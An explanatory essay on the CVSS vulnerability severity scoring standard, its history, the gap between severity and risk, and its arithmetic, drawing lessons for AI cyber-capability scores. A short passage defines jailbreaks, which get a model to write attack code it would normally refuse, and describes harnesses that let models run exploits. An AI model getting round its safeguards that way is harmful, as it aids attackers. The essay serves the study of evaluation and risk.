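# What Vulnerability Severity Scores Teach About Scoring AI Cyber Capabilities

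## What vulnerability scores and AI cyber scores are

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public standard for rating flaws in software on a scale from 0 to 10. It dates from 2004, and security teams in companies and governments use its ratings to decide which flaws to fix first. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and firms that test or advise on AI began to issue similar-looking scores that instead rate how well AI systems can break into computers and how much they help people who want to.

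### Heartbleed, from flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. One of the best known is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free code library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL lets one computer check that its connection to another is still alive by sending a "heartbeat", a short message along with its length, which the second computer sends back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the real one. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and get back the characters plus other contents of the server's memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time.

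That memory could contain passwords, or the private keys a website uses to prove its identity. The attacker didn't need an account on the server or a mistake by a user. According to the worked examples in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* (2019), one specially crafted message was enough. At the time, an estimated half a million or so web servers were exposed.

The flaw entered OpenSSL in a version released in March 2012. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently two years later, and it became public on 7 April 2014 as CVE-2014-0160. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and people in the field also call a single entry "a CVE". The number identifies the flaw but doesn't indicate how serious it is.

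The same day, OpenSSL's developers released a patch, a code change that removes a vulnerability. The patch added a check that discards any heartbeat request whose stated length is greater than its real length. A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it, and on 21 June 2014 more than 309,000 public web servers were still vulnerable.

An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, the US government's page on Heartbleed, links to several public copies of exploit code. Exploitation is the use of a vulnerability in a real attack, and many vulnerabilities that have exploits are never exploited. Heartbleed was exploited within a day, when an intruder used it on 8 April 2014 to take the social insurance numbers of 900 taxpayers from the Canada Revenue Agency in about six hours.

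### The history of CVSS

Before CVSS, a company that ran software from many suppliers had to compare ratings that measured different things. *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, by Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, describes several. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, gave scores from 0 to 180, based partly on whether internet infrastructure was at risk. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, considered whether a weakness appeared in a product's default configuration. Microsoft rated vulnerabilities as critical, important, moderate or low.

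The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US government, introduced CVSS in 2004. The Daily Swig's *Behind the scenes at the world’s most popular security vulnerability scoring system* (2019) recounts that in 2005 the council asked the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to take charge of it. Cisco, which had helped design the system with eBay and two security firms, promoted it that September as the answer to "multiple, incompatible scoring systems". Cisco's announcement also described the score as the "overall risk" that a vulnerability presents, whereas the US government's vulnerability database now uses a narrower word, "severity".

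Adoption was slow at first. eWeek's *Ratings Game* reported that vendors had largely ignored the new standard and that Microsoft was in no hurry to give up its four labels. *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Mell and Scarfone, 2007) used the first version to score a large set of vulnerabilities and found it useful, but with deficiencies that limited its ability to measure impact. The group responsible for the standard had already started on version 2 in April 2005. FIRST's *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* records that statisticians from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed the calculations, partly because the old formulas produced too little variety in the scores.

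Version 2 came out in June 2007 and version 3 in 2015. Version 3.1, released in June 2019, mostly clarified how to apply the rules. For example, scorers should assume that the target system runs in the configuration that makes it vulnerable. The current version, 4.0, came out on 1 November 2023. The National Vulnerability Database's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support* lists changes in this version, including finer distinctions in the basic metrics, a group of supplemental metrics and a different method for calculating severity. FIRST still maintains the standard through a committee of practitioners, the CVSS Special Interest Group.

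### What goes into a CVSS score

To score a vulnerability, an analyst answers a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, which CVSS calls metrics. Some are about the attack, such as whether it works over a network, needs special conditions or requires the attacker to log in first. Others are about the damage, which security specialists traditionally divide into harm to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

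The answers are written as a line of abbreviations called the vector, and a fixed equation turns the vector into the score. FIRST asks everyone who publishes a score to include the vector, so that readers can see how the score was derived. The vector holds much more information than the score. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) counts 2,592 possible vectors in version 3, while a scale from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of a tenth allows only 101 values.

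Heartbleed's scores under two versions of the standard show how the parts fit together.

| Question | Version 2 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From where can the attacker reach the flaw? | Network | Network |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | Low |
| What login or privileges does the attacker need? | None | None |
| Must a user do something? | No separate question | None |
| Does the damage extend beyond the vulnerable component? | No separate question | Unchanged (it does not) |
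| Loss of confidentiality | Partial | High |
| Loss of integrity | None | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Score | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Heartbleed's score rose by 2.5 points mainly because version 3 changed the definition of one answer, not because anyone had learned something new about the bug. Version 2 reserved its top confidentiality rating, "Complete", for flaws that reveal all of a system's data. A Heartbleed attacker gets a slice of memory they cannot choose, so the answer had to be "Partial". Red Hat's *CVE-2014-0160* shows that the software company and the National Vulnerability Database both scored the bug 5.0, with identical vectors. Version 3 allows a rating of "High" when an attacker obtains only some restricted information but its loss has a direct and serious impact, as with passwords and private keys.

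The database's staff had seen the difficulty under version 2. In their note on the Heartbleed entry, they explained that version 2 rates the effect on the vulnerable machine itself, and warned that attackers could use stolen keys and passwords in further attacks, whose impact would depend on what the system was for. Scott Moore and a co-author at IBM observed in 2015 that Heartbleed's score of 5.0 had never reflected the outrage over it. They also compared the version 2 and version 3 scores of the 21 sample vulnerabilities that FIRST had published with version 3. Two thirds had gone up, half of those by more than a point. A few had gone down, including POODLE, another widely publicised flaw in web encryption, which fell from 4.3 to 3.1.

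The scale also has named bands, and many readers look only at those and not at the decimal. For version 2 scores, the National Vulnerability Database used Low (up to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9) and High (7.0 and above). Version 3 made the bands part of the standard. It limited High to 7.0 to 8.9 and added Critical for 9.0 to 10.0 and None for exactly 0.0. Version 4.0 uses the same bands as version 3. Heartbleed was Medium under version 2 and became High under version 3. Shellshock, a flaw from the same year that let attackers take complete control of many web servers, is Critical in version 3.1, with a score of 9.8.

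All the scores given so far are base scores, which cover only the characteristics of a vulnerability that stay constant over time and across users. CVSS has other metrics for things that change over time, such as whether exploit code is available, and for the circumstances of a particular organisation. The designers expected users to fill in the organisational metrics themselves, since an outsider cannot know what a given server is for. The National Vulnerability Database supplies only base scores, with a calculator for anyone who wants to add the other metrics. In practice, "the CVSS score" of a vulnerability nearly always means its base score.

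### Who assigns the scores

New entries in the CVE catalogue come from CVE Numbering Authorities, which are organisations, many of them software vendors, permitted to issue CVE numbers. They can submit a CVSS score with each entry. For many years, analysts at NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, also aimed to examine every CVE, list the affected products and assign their own severity score, even when the submitter had already provided one.

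NIST no longer does this. The number of CVEs submitted each year rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and a backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing. The team was small: a Red Hat director quoted in CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* put it at 11 analysts, for 20,000 to 40,000 vulnerabilities a year, before a shortfall in funding made matters worse. In 2025 the database processed nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In an announcement of 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) set out a new policy:

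- The database still lists every CVE, but analysts now add details only to those that meet certain criteria, chosen to pick out flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact. The rest carry the label "lowest priority".
- Where the submitter has provided a severity score, NIST no longer routinely adds its own.
- Unprocessed entries from before March 2026 went into a "Not Scheduled" category. Flaws that attackers were already known to be exploiting were not among them, because NIST had always dealt with those first.

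Users can request an analysis or a separate score by email. NIST acknowledged that its criteria might miss some high-impact flaws.

The flow of new entries has not eased since. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that CVEs for 2026 had passed that number by 18 November. In August, NIST asked for public input on how to modernise the database for a period in which AI does much of the searching for vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). One reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek), proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system. For now, a CVSS score looked up in late 2026 is more likely than before to come only from the submitter, which in many cases is the company that made the flawed product.

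### What the AI scores rate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block others. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets around these safeguards, so that the model will, for example, write attack code it would normally refuse to write.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan. A language model on its own only produces text, but a harness that runs commands and feeds the results back lets it scan a network, try an exploit, read the error message and try again. A model's results in a hacking test therefore depend on both the model and the harness.

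CVSS rates one sort of thing, a vulnerability. The AI schemes have four different objects:

- A hacking task. Evaluators test models on exercises such as breaking into a practice server. SOLVE, a score from the evaluator Irregular, rates the difficulty of a task from 0 to 10.
- A model. The consultancy Booz Allen ranks AI models in its Cyber Weapon Index by a single score for hacking ability.
- A jailbreak, or a case of misuse. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale by the AI developer Anthropic and partners, sorts jailbreaks into five levels. Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) runs from 0 to 100 and applies to accounts that have misused its models.
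- A capability level. AI companies publish safety frameworks containing capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025, for example, has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

These schemes' designers face much the same problem as the council did in 2004. They have to reduce many separate judgements about an attack to one number or label, which people who never saw those judgements will use to make decisions. None of the schemes replaces CVSS, and a SOLVE score of 7 isn't comparable to a CVSS score of 7.

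Over two decades, users have often read CVSS scores as a measure of risk. The Red Hat director quoted by CyberScoop complained about auditors and regulators who treat one published score as valid for everyone. Critics have also objected to the arithmetic behind the scores and to how much a score depends on who assigns it. AI cyber scores could have the same problems.

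## The difference between severity and risk

A severity score describes what an attacker could do with a vulnerability. To estimate the likely harm, an organisation also needs to know how probable an attack is, how many of its systems are exposed, and what it would lose.

### Four definitions

- Severity is how bad the technical consequences of an attack would be, and how easily an attacker could cause them. It is conditional, because it assumes that somebody tries. The CVSS base score rates severity.
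- Likelihood is the probability that attackers will exploit the vulnerability, on a system they can reach, within a stated period. The period matters: 1% a month is a much higher likelihood than 1% a year.
- Exposure is the number of an organisation's systems that contain the vulnerability and that an attacker can reach.
- Risk is expected loss: likelihood multiplied by exposure, multiplied by the loss from an attack on one system.

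Severity gives some information about two of the factors in that product, but it is not itself a factor. Other things being equal, attackers are more likely to try an easy attack, and a flaw that gives them complete control of a machine makes a larger loss possible.

Art Manion, then a manager at CERT/CC and a member of the committee that maintains CVSS, used a similar scheme in the slides *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017). Manion treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and loss, and ranks loss as the most influential and vulnerability as the least. The base score informs only the vulnerability term, and Manion calls it "nearly irrelevant" to risk. Manion also describes an "identity crisis" in which people look for information to help them make decisions about risk, find a free severity number, and settle for it.

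### An example with numbers

Suppose a company has two servers that anyone on the internet can reach, each with one flaw. Flaw A scores 9.8 (Critical) because an attacker can take over the server without logging in. Flaw B scores 6.5 (Medium) because an attacker needs an ordinary user account and can then read confidential data but not change it. Few organisations run the product with flaw A and attackers have ignored it, but criminals are already using flaw B. The figures below are invented.

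| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Likelihood over one year | 0.1% | 40% |
| Exposure | 1 server | 1 server |
| Loss from an attack | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Risk (expected loss over one year) | $2,000 | $40,000 |

Flaw B carries 20 times the risk of flaw A. An attack through A would cost 20 times as much, but it is 400 times less likely. The two risks would be equal only if an attack through A cost $40 million.

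Exposure can change the order again. If the company had 50 servers with flaw A, the expected loss from A would rise to $100,000 and A would come first. If it disconnected the server with flaw B so that no attacker could reach it, the risk from B would fall to zero. The base scores would stay at 9.8 and 6.5 in both cases.

Expected loss also has limits. A company that could not survive losing $2 million might sensibly fix A first, even though B costs more on average. The likelihoods are hard to obtain too, although the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) now estimates one for each published CVE.

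### How severity came to stand in for risk

Cisco was already describing the CVSS score as a vulnerability's "overall risk" in 2005. Mandatory rules then required organisations to act on vulnerabilities based on their scores.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that handle card data. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) describes its "hard threshold", which requires these companies to patch any vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4 or more. A system with such a flaw fails regardless of what the system is for or whether anyone is attacking the flaw. Because 4.0 is the bottom of the Medium band, the rule treats a modest flaw the same as one that scores 10.

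The US government took a softer approach. The Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) is a set of NIST standards that lets security tools exchange information about flaws and settings, and a federal notice required products that check IT configurations to use it. NIST's 2010 guide to SCAP told organisations to use base scores "to assist in prioritizing the remediation of known security-related software flaws". Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, read this as a rule that a high score means a high priority. The guide's wording is milder, since it uses the word "assist" and refers to relative severity rather than risk. But the sentence mentions no input other than the base score, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the score alone is enough to set priorities.

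In a doctoral thesis at the University of Trento, Allodi pointed out that anyone who uses severity to estimate risk is assuming that attackers are equally likely to exploit every vulnerability. If that were true, sorting flaws by severity would be a reasonable way to decide what to fix first.

### Testing the score against real attacks

Allodi and Fabio Massacci, also at Trento, tested whether high scores go with real attacks. They combined four sources:

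| Source | What it lists | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database | Published vulnerabilities | 49,599 |
| Exploit-DB | Vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack is possible | 8,122 |
| Exploit kits | Vulnerabilities used in more than 90 attack tools sold on the black market | 114 |
| Symantec | Vulnerabilities that the antivirus company had seen in real attacks | 1,277 |

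An exploit kit is a website that an attacker sets up. It checks each visitor's computer for a list of flaws and tries to exploit any it finds.

Allodi and Massacci grouped version 2 scores into their own bands: high (9 and above), medium (from 6 up to 9) and low (under 6). Of the vulnerabilities in Symantec's list, 21% were low. Just over half scored less than 9, so a company that patched only the high band would have left most of the attacked flaws open.

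By their counts, someone who picked entries at random from the national database would have found a flaw on Symantec's list about 2.6% of the time. Picking only from entries that scored 6 or more would have raised the rate to 3.6%, and picking only from those that scored 9 or more would have raised it to 8.7%. A score of 9 or more therefore improved the odds, but more than nine in ten of the flaws with such a score did not appear in Symantec's data. The cut-off of 6 would also have saved little work, since 56% of the database met it. The payment card threshold of 4 includes even more.

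Raw counts like these can be misleading because Symantec might not monitor some of the software in the database, or might have been better at detecting attacks in some years than in others. To deal with this, Allodi and Massacci borrowed the case-control study from medicine, where researchers used it in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Those researchers started with patients who had the disease, found comparable people without it, and looked back at how many in each group had smoked. In Allodi and Massacci's version, the exploited vulnerabilities correspond to the patients, and a high CVSS score corresponds to smoking.

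The steps were as follows:

1. They took the vulnerabilities on Symantec's list as the cases.
2. From each of the other sources they drew a random sample that resembled the cases in its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability.
3. They counted how many vulnerabilities in the sample were on Symantec's list, separately for scores of 6 or more and for scores below 6.
4. They repeated the draw 400 times and reported the median.

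| Sample drawn from | On Symantec's list, score 6 or more | On Symantec's list, score below 6 | Median difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| National database | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 |
| Exploit-DB | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 |
| Exploit kits | 81.7% | 20.0% | 61.7 |

In the sample from the national database, 5.0% of vulnerabilities with scores of 6 or more were on Symantec's list, compared with about 4.2% of the whole sample, so choosing by score did barely better than choosing at random. Presence in an exploit kit predicted whether a vulnerability was on the list far better than its score did, though the exploit-kit figure for low scores rests on only ten vulnerabilities.

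Two measures from medical testing show where the score failed. Sensitivity is the share of exploited flaws that a test flags, and a cut-off of 6 flagged 92% of them in the matched sample. Specificity is the share of unexploited flaws that the test does not flag. It was only 24%, so about three quarters of the flaws with no observed attacks still scored medium or high.

Allodi and Massacci compared their differences with the effect of seat belts, which they put at a 43% reduction in deaths. This comparison makes CVSS look worse than it was, because the seat-belt figure is a relative reduction (43 of every 100 deaths avoided), while 3.5 is the difference in percentage points between two small probabilities. In relative terms, a flaw that scored 6 or more was 3.6 times as likely to be on Symantec's list as one that scored less. The score did carry information about likelihood, but it was still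 a poor guide to patching, because exploitation is so rare that 95 of every 100 flaws that scored 6 or more had no recorded attack.

The study also suggests why the link was weak. Half of the base score comes from a group of metrics called exploitability, a name that suggests they measure how likely a flaw is to be exploited. In all four sources, almost every vulnerability scored between 8 and 10 on that part, so it hardly separated one flaw from another. Attackers also seemed willing to put in more effort when the reward was worth it, whereas CVSS lowers the score of a flaw that takes more effort to exploit. About a third of the exploited flaws combined medium attack complexity with high impact, compared with 8% of those in the national database.

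These findings have several limits. Symantec's products record attacks on the general public and are likely to miss attacks aimed at one organisation. The list shows whether an attack occurred, not how often or how much damage it did, so the study tested severity as a guide to likelihood, not loss. The results also depended on the matching. When Allodi and Massacci added various combinations of software and year to the matching criteria, the difference for the national database ranged from 8.5 points in favour of high scores to 20 points against. They warned that matching on software added a lot of statistical noise. But specificity stayed low under every combination.

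They developed the method further in a journal article, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), which aimed to measure how much risk an organisation removes by acting on a given factor. Manion's slides cite their work for the blunter conclusion that patching by base score is "a bad investment".

### Exploitation in 2026

The gap between published and exploited flaws has widened. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The count comes from the US security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI.

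In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) calculated VulnCheck's exploitation figure of 1.4% by dividing the 495 vulnerabilities the company added to its list of known exploited ones in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. Some of the 495 were published in earlier years, so the figure is not the share of 2026's vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen mainly because more CVEs are being published. Compared with the previous six months, additions to the list grew by 10% and published CVEs by 45%.

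VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that December. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives the count as 422 out of more than 40,000. That share will rise, since evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a CVE is published.

Some people don't accept the division between severity and risk, but Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows published and exploited vulnerabilities side by side without combining them. The CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers, so the published count has grown partly for reasons unrelated to attackers.

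The number of exploited flaws is uncertain too, because it depends on who is looking:

- Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports. This is far below VulnCheck's 495 for a shorter period.
- The US government keeps its own list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 of its 495 vulnerabilities against its own decoy machines, and only 12 of those 61 were in the government's catalogue.
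- In November, attackers went after eight flaws in OpenEMR, a free system for patient records. According to Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, they began exploiting five of them within a day of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. None of the eight was in the government's catalogue in early December.

Any such count is therefore a minimum. VulnCheck also sells information about exploitation, which gives it a commercial reason to point out what other lists miss. But even if the true number were five times VulnCheck's, attackers would still be exploiting fewer than one in ten published flaws.

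*Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures on Microsoft's monthly patches from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, compared with about 100 in a typical month before June. Microsoft rated 85 of the October vulnerabilities critical, and attackers had exploited one.

Talos found that published CVEs rose by 105% over the year to October, while additions to the government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37%. If the mix of scores has stayed the same, a company that patches everything above a fixed score now has about twice as much to patch. Most of the extra work is on flaws with no known attacks.

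Attackers still use only a small share of published flaws, but they are getting to those sooner. The median time between a flaw's publication and its arrival on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Companies therefore have less time to identify the flaws that attackers will use, and severity alone is a poor way to do that.

### Is CVSS to blame?

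The maintainers of CVSS can fairly say that they never offered it as a measure of risk. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, Manion, a critic from inside the committee, agrees and calls the documentation "very clear". Manion thinks the problem is that people skip the adjustments the designers expected them to make, and that some official guidance encourages this.

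The adjustments can make a large difference. CERT/CC filled in all the version 2 metrics for the vulnerabilities it published. Manion shows that this lowered the share rated High from 47% on base metrics alone to 8%, and raised the share rated Low from 8% to 62%. Scores can also go up, as Heartbleed's did, from 5.0 to 6.4.

Version 4.0 tries to make the missing steps visible. It labels each score according to the metrics that went into it:

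- CVSS-B uses the base metrics only.
- CVSS-BT adds threat metrics, which record whether exploit code or attacks are known.
- CVSS-BE adds environmental metrics, which describe the user's own systems.
- CVSS-BTE uses all three groups.

A reader who sees "CVSS-B 9.8" can at least tell that the score doesn't account for threats or circumstances. The labels are an improvement, and adding them takes publishers almost no effort.

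But a rule such as "patch everything that scores 4.0 or more" works the same way whatever label comes with the number. Even a fully adjusted score doesn't measure risk, since no version takes a probability or a sum of money as an input. Version 3 multiplies a flaw's score by 0.94 if there is proof-of-concept code but no working exploit. That would lower flaw A in the example above from 9.8 to 9.3, although it is 400 times less likely to be exploited than flaw B. Version 2 had a metric for the proportion of an organisation's systems that a flaw affects, which is close to exposure, but version 3 removed it.

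The default settings are harder to defend. If a user leaves the threat metric blank, CVSS calculates the score as though attackers had a fully working exploit, and version 4.0 keeps this worst-case assumption. The assumption prevents a missing fact from making a flaw look safer than it is, but it also gives a user who does no work a complete-looking score to one decimal place, often labeled "Critical". Because the base score is free and the adjustments take staff time for each flaw, most users have settled for the base score.

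The payment card rule-makers and the CVSS committee therefore share the blame. The rule-makers chose to treat a severity score as a pass mark, and the committee could not have stopped them. But the committee controlled the form of the score, and it kept a form that encourages this use long after the misuse was common knowledge. A warning in the documentation was unlikely to be enough, because people share the score without the documentation.

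If an evaluator publishes an AI cyber score out of 10 and explains elsewhere that it measures only task difficulty, some readers will see the score and not the explanation. A safer design would withhold the overall score until someone has supplied the likelihood, exposure and loss, or publish the severity under a name that readers would not mistake for risk.

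## Arithmetic on ordered labels

A CVSS score depends on a questionable step even when it is used only to measure severity. Analysts rate each aspect of a vulnerability with a word such as "Low" or "High". The formula then replaces each word with a number, and multiplies and adds the numbers. Whether the result means anything depends on what kind of scale the words form.

### Four kinds of scale

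The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out four kinds of scale in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). They differ in which changes to the numbers preserve the information.

| Scale | What the values tell you | Example | Changes that lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same or different | Blood types | Swapping the labels for any others |
| Ordinal | Which comes higher | Low, middle and high income | Any renumbering that keeps the order |
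| Interval | How far apart two things are | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant |
| Ratio | How many times larger one is than the other | Length, money | Multiplying by a positive constant |

The examples of blood types and income groups come from slides on security metrics by Colorado State University.

The average of ordered labels depends on the numbers assigned to them. Suppose a company numbers its labels Low = 1, Medium = 2 and High = 3. A product with one Low flaw and one High flaw then averages 2, the same as a product with two Medium flaws. If the company uses 1, 2 and 10 instead, the order is the same, but the first product now averages 5.5 and the second still averages 2. Both numberings fit the labels equally well. For this reason, Stevens allowed the median for ordinal data but reserved the mean for interval and ratio scales.

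Probabilities and sums of money are measured on ratio scales, so it makes sense to multiply them to get an expected loss. The answers to CVSS questions are ordinal. A High loss of confidentiality is worse than a Low one, but the standard has no unit for measuring the difference.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* describes the final score as severity relative to other vulnerabilities, which is a claim about order. The score looks like a ratio scale because it starts at zero and has a decimal place, but nobody has shown that a flaw scoring 8.0 is twice as severe as one scoring 4.0. Version 3.1 also cannot produce any score between 0.0 and 1.6.

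### How the formula produces 9.8

In January 2021, the National Vulnerability Database had 73,446 vulnerabilities with version 3.1 scores. The most common combination of answers, shared by 9,979 of them, described a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, with low complexity, no login and no action by a user, and that causes a High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Version 3.1 gives each answer a weight. "Network" is 0.85, low complexity is 0.77, and "None" is 0.85 both for privileges and for user action. Each High impact is 0.56, each Low impact is 0.22 and no impact is 0. The calculation then runs as follows:

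1. Combine the three impacts by subtracting each weight from 1, multiplying the results, and subtracting the product from 1. Here that is 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 0.915.
2. Multiply by 6.42 to get the impact part of the score, 5.87.
3. Multiply the four attack weights together and then by 8.22 to get the exploitability part: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.
4. Add the two parts, which gives 9.76, and reduce any total above 10 to 10.
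5. Round up to the next tenth, which gives 9.8.

If the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component, the impact part becomes 7.52 × (*I* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*I* − 0.02)<sup>15</sup>, where *I* is the result of step 1, and the total is multiplied by 1.08. For the flaw above, this would give about 10.7, which the cap reduces to 10.0. The privilege weights also rise, from 0.62 to 0.68 for "Low" and from 0.27 to 0.50 for "High". Mell and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't explain the constants, the weights or the 15th power.

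### Changing a weight can reverse a ranking

The table shows how the scores of two flaws change when only the weight of "Low" changes. Both flaws have the same attack conditions as before. One causes a Low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other, like Heartbleed, causes a High loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability.

| Weight of a Low impact | Flaw with three Low impacts | Heartbleed |
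|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (the actual weight) | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.40 | 9.0 | 7.5 |

Every row keeps the labels in the same order, with "Low" worth more than "None" and less than "High". But raising the weight of "Low" from 0.22 to 0.25 is enough to rank the flaw with three Low impacts above Heartbleed, and a weight of 0.40 puts that flaw in the Critical band.

Which flaw should come first depends on whether three partial losses are worse than one serious loss, and a hospital might answer that differently from a bank. With the weight set at 0.22, everyone gets the same answer, and a user who sees only the scores 7.3 and 7.5 cannot tell how close the decision was.

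The committee has changed weights before. While preparing version 2, FIRST recorded an approved proposal to lower the weight of a high-complexity attack from 0.8 to 0.6. The committee wanted to spread the scores out, not to reflect any change in how hard such attacks were.

### The objection from Carnegie Mellon

Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, including Art Manion, published the best-known objection to this arithmetic in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). Their argument has four premises:

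1. The answers that go into CVSS are ordinal. They have an order but no distances.
2. Adding or multiplying ordinal values has no meaning in itself. "Fastest + fastest" is nonsense, and writing "1" in place of "fastest" doesn't help.
3. The CVSS formula replaces ordinal answers with numbers and does arithmetic on them.
4. Someone could still justify such a formula with evidence or theory, but the specification offers neither. It doesn't explain how the designers ranked their initial set of vulnerabilities, or how they decided the relative importance of each metric.

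They concluded that the formula "commits a data type error", that its designers must prove that it works, and that its output is unreliable until they do. Spring and the others wanted a reason to believe in any set of weights, so changing a weight from 0.77 to 0.81 would not address their objection.

In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Aitel (2019) recommended the paper to a security mailing list and called CVSS a "buggy compression algorithm" for putting qualitative data on a number line. Manion (2019) made the point as a joke in the slides *Modifying CVSS for ICS and Other Meaningful Uses*, with a calculation that rounds any CVSS score to a whole number, doubles it, adds 9, subtracts 3, halves the result, subtracts the rounded score and adds 8. Each step is correct arithmetic, but the answer is always 11, so it contains no information about the vulnerability.

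The first and third premises are plainly true. The second is true of labels on their own, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the designers of version 3 did not choose the weights one at a time and hope for the best. Mell and colleagues describe how they worked in 2014 and 2015:

- Committee members wrote vectors for a set of real vulnerabilities and gave each one of five labels: Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High or Critical.
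- They set a range of scores for each label, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for High. There were only four ranges for five labels, so MedLow could go into Low or Medium, and MedHigh into Medium or High.
- They hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put every vector in its range.
- The mathematicians could not find one, so the committee accepted an equation that missed a range by up to 0.5 points.

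The weights are therefore more like constants in a fitted curve than measurements. If the whole equation reproduces the experts' judgements, it doesn't matter that 0.85 has no meaning of its own. But FIRST did not publish the data needed to repeat the exercise, so outsiders could not check whether the equation reproduced those judgements. The fourth premise was the strongest part of the case.

The tolerance of 0.5 describes how far the worst-placed vector in the committee's sample fell outside its range. A vector that the experts labelled High and the formula scored 8.9 has an error of zero. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, misread the tolerance as meaning that every score is accurate to within half a point, and calculated that a score of 8.9 is "really 60% high, 40% critical". Spring later co-wrote the report by Mell and colleagues, which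 warns against this interpretation.

The 2019 paper's practical proposal, which became the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), turns qualitative answers into a qualitative decision without using numbers, so it doesn't depend on that calculation.

### The case against strict rules about scales

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's rules since the 1950s. Frederic Lord, who worked on the theory of educational tests, attacked them with a story in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor sells football shirt numbers from a machine, and the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. The professor asks a statistician whether the machine has been giving out numbers at random. The statistician averages the team's numbers, and the professor objects that shirt numbers are only names. The average still answers the question, because a random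 draw would almost never produce one so low.

Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson developed the argument in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993). In their view, scale type depends on the question as well as the data. They describe a reception where guests received numbered tickets on arrival, and ticket 126 won a prize. Guests correctly used the winning number in three ways. One checked whether her ticket matched, treating the number as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, treating it as a count. Another guest, with ticket 56, realised that he had arrived too early to win, treating it as a position in an order.

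Stevens had already conceded some of this in his 1946 article, where he wrote that researchers often get useful results by averaging ordinal data, even though strictly they should not.

These arguments refute the claim that arithmetic on ordinal data is always wrong, but they don't show that any particular calculation is right. Lord's statistician could draw a conclusion about the machine because the question was about the numbers themselves. The same average would not measure how well the first-year team played. Similarly, if a company's average CVSS score falls from 7.4 to 6.9, the drop describes its list of scores but doesn't measure how much safer the company has become.

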